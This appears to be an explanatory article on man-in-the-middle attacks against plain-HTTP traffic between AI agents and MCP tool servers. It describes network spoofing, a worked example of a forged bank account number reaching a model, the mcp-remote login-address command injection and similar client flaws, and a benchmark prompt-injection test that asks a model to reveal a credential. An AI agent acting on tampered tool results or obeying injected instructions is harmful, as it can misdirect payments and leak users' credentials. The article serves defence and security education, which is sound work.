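# Man-in-the-middle attacks on unencrypted AI tool-server traffic, and how encryption and endpoint allow-lists limit them

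## What do an AI agent and a tool server send each other?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as looking up a file, querying a database or sending a message. The model only produces text, so the program around it turns some of that text into requests to other programs, called tool servers, and returns their answers to the model. The most common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and tool servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol blog reported in late 2025 that Anthropic had donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. The main MCP software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).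 Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but the format is clearly in wide use.

Many of these messages cross a network, some without encryption. This allows a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone relays the unencrypted traffic between two parties and can read or change it. The harm depends on what the messages contain and on what the receiving program and the model do with them.

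### Host, client, model and server

The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and controls which connections are allowed. For each tool server the user has added, the host creates one client, a component that communicates only with that server. The tool server is a separate program that offers functions to call, and it may run on the user's own computer or in a data centre abroad. The model does not connect to the network itself and receives only the text that the host gives it.

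Each part relies on assumptions about the others. The user relies on the host to ask before anything risky happens and to protect private information. The Model Context Protocol architecture page assigns that privacy duty to the host, which keeps the full conversation and gives a server only the context it needs. A server that checks its callers relies on a credential in the request. The client relies on the connection and treats any response from the address it called as the server's own.

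The model has the least information for judging whether a message is genuine. Tool descriptions, which explain what a tool does and how to call it, and tool results, the data a server returns after a call, reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's question. Neither carries a signature that the model or the client could check. The Model Context Protocol page on tools tells clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are the server's hints about how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. This rule assumes that the client knows which server it is talking to. If the connection provides no proof of identity, a client can follow the rule and still trust an impostor's annotations.

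### One question, from tool list to answer

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks the assistant whether to take an umbrella in Oslo. Under the current revision of MCP, named 2026-07-28 after its release date, the exchange goes as follows.

The client first sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools the server offers. For each tool, the reply gives a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool expects. The host places these entries in the model's context. The reply also includes a hint about how long the client may keep the list before asking again, so a single reply can supply the model's information about its tools for many later questions.

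The model reads the question alongside the list of tools and picks one. MCP leaves this choice to the model by design, so the user doesn't have to select a tool. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the inputs to the user before sending them. Because these are only recommendations, an application that runs every call without asking the user still conforms to the standard.

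If nothing stops the call, the client sends it. The message is a short piece of JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": { "city": "Oslo" }
  }
}
```

A real request also includes metadata, omitted here, with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The `id` is a serial number that lets the client match the reply to the request. It does not verify who sent the reply, because anyone who can read the request can copy the `id` into a forged reply.

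When the call travels over HTTP, the client repeats the method and the tool's name in the headers so that equipment along the way can route the request without reading the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page requires the server to reject a request whose headers and body disagree. This check catches faulty software and some careless tampering, but an attacker who can rewrite the body can also rewrite the headers to match.

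The server looks up the forecast and returns a result with the same `id`. A result may hold text, images, audio, links or structured data. The host adds it to the model's context, and the model either writes an answer for the user or requests another tool call. Error messages are usually added to the context too, since the specification recommends giving them to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. The specification also recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. However, checking a result against a schema only verifies its form, so a false forecast in the correct format would pass.

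A server can also ask for more input, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, before it finishes a call. The client then gets the answer, from the user if necessary, and resends the original call with the answer attached. A reply from the network can therefore show the user a question as well as supply text to the model.

In the previous revision of MCP, the client began with a handshake, a request named `initialize`, and the server could then issue a session identifier for the client to send with later messages. The July 2026 release removed both so that a company can run many copies of a server and let any copy answer any request. Every request is now self-contained, and a client can request a server's capabilities in advance through an optional call. The change had little effect on security over an unencrypted connection, because neither the handshake nor the identifier proved the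 server's identity, and an eavesdropper could read both. It does make an attack simpler to describe, because each request and its reply form a complete exchange.

Older software will keep using the handshake for some time, and the Model Context Protocol overview of transports allows newer programs to fall back to it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next revision.

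### On one computer or across a network

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. A message means the same thing on both, but the transports differ in who else can reach the messages.

With standard input and output (stdio), the client starts the tool server as a program on the same computer, and the two exchange lines of text through the operating system. These messages never travel over a network. The server may still contact the internet to do its work, but that traffic is separate.

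With the other transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs on its own and waits for web requests. The client sends each message as a separate request to the server's endpoint, a network address made up of a scheme, host, port and path. In the specification's example, `https://example.com/mcp`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `example.com` and the path is `/mcp`. The choice between `http` and `https`, a one-letter difference in a configuration file, determines whether the connection is protected. Plain HTTP has no encryption, no integrity check and no proof of the server's identity. HTTPS sends the same traffic inside TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection, detects changes to the traffic and authenticates the server.

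HTTP traffic can stay within one computer if the server listens on a loopback address such as 127.0.0.1, as the specification recommends for servers that run locally. If the developer changes this one setting so that the server listens on all network interfaces, other machines on the office network or café Wi-Fi may be able to connect to it unless a firewall blocks them.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes MCP's original design as one AI application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a local server process over stdio. This is awkward for an organisation because every employee needs a copy of the server, every copy needs updates, and each laptop may need its own credentials for the database behind the tool. With a shared server, the organisation can manage updates and credentials in one place. According to the Model Context Protocol's introduction to its architecture, a local stdio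 server typically serves a single client, while a remote HTTP server typically serves many.

Software companies run remote servers partly so that customers can connect an agent to a product without installing anything. The July 2026 announcement includes endorsements from several such firms. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it handles each month, and Manufact says it hosts thousands of MCP servers. These figures come from companies praising a release that they helped to test or build on, not from a survey. They do fit the direction of the standard, whose latest revision mostly concerns servers that answer many clients over HTTP.

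Some tool servers have to run inside a company's office network because the data that makes an agent useful is often in systems that the public internet cannot reach. Staff connect to these servers over the local network. Plain HTTP is most tempting here, because the network feels private and setting up HTTPS for an internal machine takes some effort.

### Where the client logs in

A server that guards private data must identify whom a client is acting for. MCP makes authorization optional. For HTTP servers that use it, the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization specification builds on OAuth, the system behind most "log in with" buttons. That specification and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) put the steps in the same order. First, the client sends a request without credentials, and the server refuses it. The client then fetches the server's authorization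 metadata, a document that identifies the login server (formally, the authorization server) where it can obtain access tokens. The refusal may include the address of this document. The client fetches a second document from the login server to get the exact addresses for the login, and the user typically approves the access in a browser. The client then receives an access token, a string that gives its holder access to the service, and attaches it to every later request.

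An attacker intercepting the connection can exploit both the metadata and the token. The client uses the metadata to decide where to connect next, so an attacker who alters it can influence that choice before any tool has run. A stolen token is useful because a server generally accepts it from anyone who presents it. The specification requires HTTPS at every endpoint of the login server and requires implementations to follow OAuth's wider rules on secure communication, but an attacker can still read a safely obtained token if the client then sends it to a tool server over plain HTTP. The specification recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use them, but according to the roadmap, existing servers depend on API keys that users paste in by hand and on long-lived refresh tokens (credentials for obtaining new access tokens). The maintainers plan to adopt a scheme in which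 the client must also prove that it holds a secret key, which would make a copied token much less useful by itself.

### What the attacker controls

In this threat model (the set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do), the attacker controls part of the path between the client and the server, but neither of those two machines. That part might be another device on the same Wi-Fi that has diverted the traffic, or a router the attacker has taken over. The user's computer is free of malware, the server runs the code its owner installed, and the attacker has no password for either.

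An attacker in that position can read, withhold or change any message sent over plain HTTP, or answer in the server's place. Requests reveal what the user is working on and any token they carry. An altered request can make a legitimate server do something the user never asked for, such as deleting a record instead of reading it, if the user's own access allows it. In the server's replies, a changed tool list misinforms the model about its tools, a changed result gives it false data or instructions, and changed metadata misdirects the client's login. The attacker does not need to break into either machine to do any of this, though an altered reply may provide a way into one later.

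The assumption about the server limits the scope most. A tool server with a malicious owner can send the same false descriptions and results over an encrypted connection. An honest server can do so too if it passes on a web page with an attacker's instructions hidden in it. In both cases the harmful text is already in the message when it leaves the server, so protecting the connection does not remove it.

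## How can someone on the same network change the messages?

To change a tool server's messages, an attacker needs the client's traffic to pass through a machine they control. Local networks make this easier because computers on them accept much of the information they need without checking who sent it. A laptop has to find out which Wi-Fi network to join, which settings to use there, which numerical address belongs to the server's name, and which device on the network has that address. A false answer to any of these questions can send the laptop's traffic to the attacker's machine.

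### Getting onto the path

Devices on a local network deliver data to each other by hardware address, a number that identifies each network card. To find the hardware address for an IP address, a computer broadcasts a request to the whole local network using the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) and stores the answer. Any device can reply, and nothing in the reply proves that it came from the right one. An attacker can send a false reply that makes the laptop pair the tool server's IP address with the attacker's hardware address, so the laptop sends its requests to the attacker. If the server is outside the local network, the attacker impersonates the router instead, because outgoing traffic goes through it. To receive traffic in both directions, the attacker also sends the server or router a false reply about the laptop.

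ARP requests don't cross routers, so the attacker needs a device on the same local network, such as a visitor's laptop or a hacked printer. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a hypothetical developer on public Wi-Fi who loses API keys and database credentials this way.

A rogue access point works one step earlier, when a laptop joins the network. Laptops recognise Wi-Fi networks largely by name, and anyone within radio range can broadcast the same name as the office or the café. A laptop that joins the impostor sends its traffic through the attacker's device. The name is enough to imitate an open network, but if the network has a shared password, the attacker also needs that password, which everyone who has used the network has known. *AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks between users of the same Wi-Fi network,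 lists rogue access points as a threat to the shared-password modes of WPA2 and WPA3, the current Wi-Fi security standards. The "Enterprise" modes, which give each user separate credentials, resist the basic attack. Even there, the researchers intercepted messages between an access point and its login server on a test network and worked out the weak password protecting them, which was enough to set up a convincing impostor.

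When a laptop joins a network, it asks for its settings through the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP). The reply tells it which router and which Domain Name System (DNS) server to use. DNS turns a name such as `example.com` into an IP address. An attacker on the same local network can answer before the real DHCP server does and name their own machine as the router or the DNS server. An attacker who controls the DNS server, or who can see the laptop's query and answer it first, can return a false IP address. The laptop then connects to the wrong machine even though it looked up the tool server's correct name. If the client's configuration gives the server's IP address instead of a name, false DNS answers have no effect, but false ARP answers still work. Zhou and colleagues warn that false DNS records and DHCP settings can keep working after the attacker has left the path.

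When an attacker takes over the router, all of the laptop's records may still be correct because the router is the genuine one, and the laptop cannot tell that someone else controls it. The attacker needs a stolen administrator password or an unpatched flaw, and can be in another country. According to the FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026), Russian military intelligence has broken into home and small-office routers worldwide since at least 2024. The attackers changed the routers' DHCP and DNS settings, and the laptops and phones behind each router picked up the new settings automatically. The attackers' DNS servers then gave false answers for selected services, including the web version of Microsoft Outlook, and the attackers collected passwords and authentication tokens.

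A British advisory on the same campaign, republished by Wired-Gov as *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), calls the operations opportunistic. The FBI says the attackers compromised routers indiscriminately and only afterwards picked out the victims of interest. Neither source mentions tool servers, but a false DNS answer redirects an MCP client the same way it redirects a mail program.

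### Why the client cannot detect the change

According to the FBI, the attackers could read encrypted traffic only if the user clicked past a certificate warning. Plain HTTP doesn't use certificates, so the user sees no such warning. This is a particular problem inside companies because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, internal websites and services are more likely than public ones to use unencrypted connections.

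A plain HTTP reply has a status code, some headers and a body, all ordinary text that anyone on the path can write. The client may have sent an access token with its request, but the token only identifies the client and can't confirm that the reply came from the server.

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which splits HTTP messages into pieces and delivers them in order, attaches a checksum to each piece, but this protects only against accidental damage. The sender treats the data as a series of 16-bit numbers, adds them up and stores a value derived from the total. The receiver repeats the sum and discards the piece if the values differ. Random damage goes undetected about once in 65,536 cases, the number of values that 16 bits can take. The sum involves no secret, so anyone who changes the data can compute a new checksum to match. The attacker's computer usually does this automatically,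 because it holds one TCP connection with the client and another with the server and produces correct checksums for everything it sends. A check that detects deliberate changes would have to depend on a key the attacker doesn't have, and plain HTTP has no keys.

A Wi-Fi password doesn't stop an attacker on the same network from changing HTTP messages. Wi-Fi encryption protects data only on the radio link between the laptop and the access point, which decrypts the data before passing it on. An attacker who diverts the traffic after that receives plain HTTP.

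### One altered field

Suppose a company keeps its supplier records on an internal tool server at `http://suppliers.example.com/mcp`. An employee asks the assistant which bank account the company uses to pay a supplier, Norvik Paper. The employee's laptop and the server are on the same local network, where an attacker's device has already sent both of them false ARP replies.

The model chooses a tool named `get_supplier`, and the client prepares a request with the `id` 12. DNS gives the correct IP address for the server. The laptop then looks up the matching hardware address in its own records, finds the attacker's, and sends the request there. The attacker's device accepts the connection as if it were the server, opens a second connection to the real server and forwards the request unchanged. The server finds the record and sends this reply, shortened here:

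```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Norvik Paper: account 5501 2207" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The attacker's device replaces the account number with `8830 1946` and forwards the rest unchanged. The new number has as many characters as the old one, so the header that gives the reply's length stays correct. If the replacement were longer, the attacker would have to update that header too.

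The client receives a successful HTTP response containing valid JSON. The `id` matches the request, and the result has the expected form. The host adds the text to the model's context, and the model generates instructions for the employee to pay account 8830 1946. If the agent can also prepare payments, it may put the false number straight into a draft payment.

The employee would probably notice nothing. In a Wi-Fi test by Zhou and colleagues, which diverted the traffic in a different way, interception worked in all 15 runs and lost about 2% to 7% of the data. TCP resends lost data, so the victim of such an attack would notice a slower connection at most. The server's log would show an ordinary request and a correct answer. The company could find the change by comparing that log with the client's own record of the reply, but few people would think to do this before the money was gone.

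### Reading, altering and impersonating

The same position on the path allows the attacker to do several things, which leave different traces at the two ends.

| What the attacker does | What the server receives | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the traffic | The original request | The original reply |
| Alters a reply | The original request | A changed reply |
| Alters a request | A changed request | The reply to the changed request, which the attacker may also edit |
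| Impersonates the server | Nothing | A reply that the attacker wrote |

Reading the messages is the easiest attack and leaves the least evidence. An open Wi-Fi network doesn't encrypt the radio link, so a nearby attacker may be able to read the messages without diverting them. In the supplier example, the attacker would learn the account number and any access token in the request.

An attacker can change as little as one number in a reply and leave every other answer from the server correct, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The consequences can be worse if the client has a flaw. Shen and colleagues cite CVE-2025-6514, a bug that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer.

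The attacker could instead alter the request, replacing the call to `get_supplier` with a call to a tool that edits the record, provided the employee has permission to edit it. The false account number would then be stored in the company's database and returned to every colleague who looked it up, including those on safe networks. The server would log the edit under the employee's account, because the request carried the employee's token. An approval prompt on the laptop would not prevent this, because the employee would have approved the harmless request before the attacker altered it.

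An impersonator doesn't contact the real server, which suits an attacker who can give a false DNS answer but has no access to the company's network. The impersonator has to invent every reply, so an employee who asks for familiar data may notice that the replies are wrong. That matters less if the attacker only wants the token, because the client sends it with the request, before receiving any reply.

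### The MCPSecBench test

*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of interception on real AI applications. The benchmark contains 17 types of attack on the client, the protocol, the server and the host, and includes tool servers, prompts, attack scripts and software that operates the applications' windows automatically. In the February 2026 version, the researchers ran each attack 15 times on each of three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. A run counts as a success if the attack breaks one of the benchmark's security rules, and as a refusal if the application or the model detects the attack and declines to continue.

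For the man-in-the-middle attack, Yang and colleagues placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the clients and the servers. The attack succeeded in every run on all three platforms, with no refusals. An earlier version of the study, which tested older releases of Claude Desktop and Cursor, had the same result. They attribute the attack's success to the lack of encryption and authentication on the connections.

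The meaning of "success" needs some care. The benchmark's rule for the protocol is that every message a client or server receives must be one that an authenticated party sent, without changes. The paper defines a man-in-the-middle attack as a breach of this rule, where *m* is the message sent and *m′* is the message that arrives:

$$\text{Sent}(m) \wedge \big(\text{Leaked}(m) \vee (\text{Received}(m') \wedge m' \neq m)\big)$$

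Under this definition, an attack succeeds if an outsider reads a message or if the message that arrives differs from the one sent. A run in which the proxy only reads the traffic therefore counts as a success. Yang and colleagues say that an attacker in the proxy's position can intercept, replay and modify messages, but they don't report which messages their proxy changed or how the models reacted. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that 45 altered messages fooled 45 clients.

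The benchmark also includes a prompt injection test, in which a user's prompt tells the model to ignore a tool's rules and reveal a credential. Claude Desktop refused every time, while Cursor never refused. A model can refuse in that test because the suspicious instruction is in the text it receives. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts the message before it reaches the model, so the model has nothing to judge, and a more cautious model is unlikely to do better. The researchers also tested two add-on protections for agents, but only against 11 of the attacks, which did not include the man-in-the-middle attack.

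Because the researchers placed the proxy themselves, the test doesn't measure how hard it is to get onto the network path or how many real connections lack encryption. They also report no comparison with HTTPS. Their remark about missing encryption describes the connections they tested and doesn't show that these applications can't use encrypted ones. The results are also difficult for outsiders to check, because *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025), the benchmark's public code repository, describes its results folder as covering only OpenAI. This hardly matters for the narrow point that someone on the path can read and change unprotected messages, since that follows from how plain HTTP works.

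### Defences in the network

An organisation that runs its own network can block some of the ways an attacker gets onto the path between client and server. With ARP inspection, a switch checks each ARP answer against a record of which IP address the DHCP server gave to which device, and discards answers that don't match. Many business switches can also reject DHCP answers that don't come from the real DHCP server.

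On Wi-Fi, the usual measure is client isolation, in which the access point refuses to pass traffic directly between the devices connected to it. Zhou and colleagues confirm that this stops false ARP answers. But no standard defines client isolation, and manufacturers implement it differently. The researchers tested five recent home routers and two open-source router systems, and each was vulnerable to at least one other attack by someone already connected. They also tested two university networks, using only their own devices as victims. There, a device on the open guest network could intercept traffic sent to a device on the protected network. That traffic would include a tool server's replies. ARP inspection doesn't prevent these attacks, because they work at a lower level, by manipulating the access point's and the switch's records of where each device is connected.

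Client isolation also blocks some legitimate uses. If a team shares a tool server on a colleague's laptop, isolation cuts the team off from it. The organisation would have to move the server to a wired machine that the access point lets Wi-Fi users reach.

Segmentation works better. It divides one physical network into several virtual ones (VLANs), so a device in one segment cannot send traffic to another or listen in on it except through a router that applies the organisation's rules. When Zhou and colleagues put guest Wi-Fi into its own VLAN on one business access point, their attacks stopped working. But only a few of the devices they examined seemed to support VLANs without extra software. Segmentation also doesn't stop attacks within a segment, so an infected staff laptop can still divert the traffic of the laptops around it. Encrypting the local links with a standard called MACsec would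 address this. Zhou and colleagues found that MACsec works alongside WPA2 and WPA3 and leaves an attacker able only to disrupt the connection, but the organisation has to install keys on the devices that use it.

These measures all depend on equipment the organisation controls. An employee in a hotel or at home uses someone else's access point and router, and the client cannot check whether that network inspects ARP answers or isolates its users. The FBI suggests that organisations with remote staff review their use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between the laptop and the company's network wherever the laptop is. A VPN protects the messages only while it is running, and only as far as the end of the encrypted tunnel.

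A client can leak data outside the office even if its server is reachable only through the office network or VPN. When the client is away from the office and off the VPN, a DNS lookup for the server's internal name normally fails, and the client sends nothing. If an attacker on the local network answers DNS queries, the lookup succeeds, and a client configured with a plain HTTP endpoint sends its request, including any access token, to the attacker.

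## How did one altered reply let an attacker run programs on the user's computer?

An attacker who answers in a tool server's place can steal a token or change an account number even if the client works as intended. If the client has a bug, the attacker may also be able to take over the user's computer. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes such a bug in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote tool servers. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running programs on someone else's machine.) One reply containing a malicious login address could make mcp-remote run the attacker's commands.

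The software company JFrog disclosed the bug, listed as CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalogue of software flaws, on 9 July 2025. Earlier research had shown that malicious tool servers were a risk to clients, but JFrog said this was the first full remote code execution on a client's operating system in a real-world scenario.

The malicious address arrives while mcp-remote is still connecting, before the language model has received a list of tools. So neither a cautious model nor a prompt that asks the user to approve each tool call can stop the attack.

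### Why people used mcp-remote

When companies began to offer tool servers over the internet, most AI applications could only use servers on the same computer, through stdio. mcp-remote lets these applications use remote servers. The application starts mcp-remote as if it were a local tool server and exchanges messages with it over stdio, while mcp-remote passes those messages to the remote server over HTTP. It also handles the login if the server requires one.

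The tool's documentation, *MCP Remote*, describes it as a working proof of concept that users should consider experimental, and advises them to remove it once their application can connect and log in to remote servers by itself. Many people relied on it anyway. JFrog found it in Cloudflare's official documentation, in a guide from the login company Auth0 and on the blog of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By July 2025, Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop could connect to remote servers directly, but mcp-remote remained in use. Snyk's *mcp-remote vulnerabilities* lists about 226,600 downloads a week, averaged over a year.

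The tool was appealing partly because it was easy to set up. The user adds one entry to the application's configuration file, with the tool's name and the server's address. In JFrog's sample entry, the address begins with `http://`.

### From a refused request to a running program

To demonstrate the attack, JFrog set up a malicious tool server and connected to it with mcp-remote. The steps follow the normal MCP login until the last one:

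1. The AI application starts mcp-remote, which sends a first request to the address in the configuration file.
2. The server refuses the request with status code 401, which tells the client to log in.
3. mcp-remote asks for the document that identifies the login server. The malicious server refuses this request too, so mcp-remote assumes that the tool server is also the login server.
4. mcp-remote fetches the login server's authorization metadata, which includes the address of the login page.
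5. mcp-remote registers itself with the server, which gives a valid answer so that the process continues.
6. mcp-remote adds some parameters to the login address and hands it to a software library named `open`, which has the operating system open it.

An honest server's metadata, shortened here, might look like this:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://suppliers.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://suppliers.example.com/authorize",
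  "token_endpoint": "https://suppliers.example.com/token"
}
```

The `authorization_endpoint` field normally holds the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. In the attack, the attacker replaces this address with one that doesn't lead to a web page. The affected versions accepted any valid URL, and a URL can also refer to a file on the user's own computer. In the demonstration, the Windows calculator opened instead of a login page. Researchers often use the calculator in such demonstrations because it is harmless and easy to see when it opens.

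The `https` addresses in the example do not protect the document that contains them if the client fetches it over plain HTTP.

Suppose the employee in the supplier example connects through an affected version of mcp-remote, and the supplier server provides its own login metadata over plain HTTP. The attacker's device can alter only the `authorization_endpoint` and forward everything else unchanged. If the metadata comes from a separate login server over HTTPS, the attacker can't alter it in transit, but can refuse the request in step 3 as the malicious server did. mcp-remote then requests the metadata from the tool server's address, and the attacker answers. The attack works even if the real server doesn't require a login, because the attacker can also forge the refusal in step 2.

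### An address treated as a command

MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), the official record of the flaw, attributes it to crafted input in the login address. This kind of error is called command injection. A program inserts outside data into text that another program reads as instructions, and if the data contains a valid command, the second program runs it.

In this case, the second program was PowerShell, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) included with Windows. To open an address on Windows, the `open` library put the address inside a PowerShell command. PowerShell treats certain sequences of characters as commands even in the middle of other text, so whoever wrote the login address could also write part of the command.

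JFrog's researchers gained full control in stages. An address that pointed to a program already on the computer would start it, but they could not pass it any arguments, the extra instructions that tell a program what to do. An address that pointed to a program on another machine also worked, but Windows showed a security warning before running it. They then put a command inside the address for PowerShell to run. At first this command could not have arguments either, because the URL check replaced every space with other characters. Eventually they found a form of address that kept its spaces, which let them run any command. The URL check was meant to produce well-formed addresses, and had hindered the attack only by accident.

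The effects were more limited on macOS and Linux, where the library passes the address directly to the system's opening command. The address doesn't go through a shell, so commands inside it don't run. An attacker could still use an address to start a program but had little control over its arguments. JFrog says full command execution may be possible on these systems with further research.

An injected command runs with the user's own permissions, so it can read the user's files and use their credentials. According to *MCP Remote*, mcp-remote keeps all its credential information in one folder in the user's home directory. An attacker could copy the tokens in that folder and use them on other servers the user had reached through mcp-remote, including servers with HTTPS.

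According to Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned*, a study of similar flaws in MCP clients, the `open` library's developers had warned on its download page that it makes no security guarantees and that programs must clean untrusted input before passing it on. A developer could easily overlook that a login address is untrusted input, because on most websites the "log in with" button leads to an address that the site's developer chose in advance. An MCP client instead gets the address from whichever server the user has added, possibly one it has never contacted before. Obsidian Security says this created a threat that had never been widespread in systems using OAuth.

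### Malicious servers and office networks

JFrog describes two ways to carry out the attack. In the first, the user connects to a server that is malicious from the start or that an attacker has taken over. In the second, the server is legitimate, but the client connects over plain HTTP and an attacker on the local network takes control of the traffic. JFrog considers the second likely inside local networks, because clients are more likely to trust a server there and to connect to it without encryption.

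This is a judgement, since JFrog doesn't count how many users of mcp-remote had such a connection. There is evidence that some products encourage one. mcp-remote's current documentation describes an `--allow-http` option for connecting without encryption, and Lunar.dev's *Connect to Remote Instance* instructs users to add it. They need it because the open-source version of Lunar.dev's MCPX doesn't support HTTPS, and mcp-remote blocks unencrypted connections by default. Lunar.dev strongly recommends keeping a connection to a remote machine within a private cloud network, yet the address in its sample configuration is public. The sample uses mcp-remote 0.1.21, which has the fix for CVE-2025-6514, so it shows that people use plain HTTP in practice but not that these users were vulnerable to this attack.

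*MCP Remote* restricts the option to secure private networks where nobody can intercept the traffic, but users can rarely tell whether their network meets that condition.

The published descriptions of the flaw give more attention to the first scenario, in which the user connects to an untrusted server. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the formal advisory, mentions only untrusted servers in its title and summary. A company that used mcp-remote only with its own internal server over plain HTTP could have read this and wrongly concluded that the flaw did not affect it.

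The severity score also fits the first scenario better. JFrog rates the flaw 9.6, or "critical", on the standard 10-point CVSS scale, treating the attack as low-complexity. Under the CVSS rules, an attack is high-complexity if the attacker must first get onto the network path. Changing only that rating lowers the score to 8.3, which is "high", although the damage to the victim is the same. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of disclosure, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025).

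### What each remedy closes

The flaw affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Glen Maddern, who maintains the tool, fixed it in version 0.1.16. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* reports that the fix came out in June 2025, the month before the disclosure, and that it cleans the address so that commands from the server can't run. JFrog mainly recommends updating. As an alternative, it advises users to connect only to trusted servers, which protects against malicious server operators, and to do so over HTTPS, which protects against attackers who alter replies in transit.

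| Remedy | Malicious or hijacked server | Attacker altering plain HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Update to version 0.1.16 or later | Removes the bug | Removes the bug |
| Connect over HTTPS | No effect | Blocks the attack |
| Connect only to trusted servers | Lowers the risk | No effect |

HTTPS protects the login address in transit only if the client checks the server's certificate, and it has no effect on what a malicious server sends. Choosing servers carefully makes connecting to a malicious one less likely, but an attacker may later break into a trustworthy one. Careful choice also gives no protection over plain HTTP, because the dangerous reply does not come from the server the user chose.

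The update is the only measure that works on its own in both scenarios, but users may not get it automatically. The usual configuration starts mcp-remote through npx, a tool that downloads a software package and runs it. npx may keep using a copy it downloaded earlier, so a user who set up the connection before June 2025 could still be running an affected version. *MCP Remote* explains that adding `@latest` to the package name makes npx check for a new version each time. But the computer then runs every new release without anyone having reviewed it. An organisation that wants more control can specify an exact version, as long as it is 0.1.16 or later and someone updates it when the next fix comes out.

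Updating removes this bug but leaves the connection unencrypted, so an attacker on the path can use any similar bug that someone finds later. JFrog expected more such bugs.

### The same mistake in other clients

On 12 July 2025, three days after the disclosure, the security company Veria Labs reported a similar flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025), Claude Code did reject login addresses that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`. But on Windows it then passed the address to a shell, which can interpret characters in an ordinary web address as the start of another command. The next version used PowerShell instead of the older Windows shell, and the researchers adapted their address to it. Anthropic finally fixed the flaw by opening addresses without a shell.

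Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, used the same `open` library as mcp-remote and had the same weakness. Google replaced the library with its own code, which still used PowerShell but neutralised the quotation marks in the address. Veria Labs says this works but considers it less robust than Anthropic's solution.

A related flaw in the code editor Cursor became public in October 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-61591* (2025), an attacker posing as a tool server during login could inject commands into Cursor 1.7 and earlier and run them with the user's full privileges. At that time, the record listed a patch but no fixed release.

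Clients that run in a web browser can make the same mistake without using a shell. A URL can contain JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which the browser may run when the client opens the URL. Veria Labs used such a URL against MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing tool servers. The code stole a password-like token from the page and used it to send commands to a helper program on the same computer, which could start any other program. ChatGPT also opened the login address without checking it, but the attack failed because OpenAI had set a content security policy, which limits the code a page may run.

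The researchers tested these clients with malicious servers rather than by altering network traffic. An attacker who alters a reply sent over plain HTTP should get the same result, because the client receives the same reply and cannot verify who wrote it.

Anthropic also changed the MCP software kit for TypeScript, a programming language common among MCP developers, to reject several dangerous kinds of login address. Veria Labs considers this the most effective fix because many clients are built on the kit and needed no separate repair. It would not have prevented the Claude Code flaw, though, because the address in that case began like an ordinary web address.

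### Rules for login addresses

Obsidian Security argued that the MCP specification should give developers clearer instructions on handling addresses from servers. Model Context Protocol's security guidance now has a section on this, with requirements that match the failures in these clients:

- A client must accept only login addresses that begin with `http://` or `https://`. Plain `http://` is acceptable only for loopback addresses during development.
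- It must reject addresses that point to local files or contain code.
- It must not use a shell to open an address.
- It must check and clean every URL that it receives from a server, which includes rejecting characters that a shell could interpret.

The guidance recommends checking addresses against a list of permitted schemes instead of a list of forbidden ones. In the mcp-remote case, the address that gave JFrog full control on Windows began with an invented scheme, which no list of known dangerous schemes would have included. The Claude Code case shows why the ban on shells is also necessary, since that client already had a list of permitted schemes.

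Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, clients should also require HTTPS in production for all login-related addresses, including those from which they fetch metadata. A client that follows this advice won't read metadata sent over plain HTTP, so an attacker on an office network can't alter the login address in it. But clients don't have to follow the advice, and developers are also told to provide a way to turn the requirement off for testing.

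These rules prevent a login address from running a program. They do not ensure that the address belongs to the right organisation, so a client that follows all of them may still open a fake login page if the attacker hosts it on an HTTPS site.

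## What can an altered message do when the client has no bug?

Updating mcp-remote removes the flaw that let a login address run commands, but an attacker can still alter messages sent over plain HTTP and steal the tokens in them, even if every program works as intended. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found in *Breaking the Protocol* that MCP messages have no built-in authentication, integrity check or replay protection. MCP relies on TLS for these.

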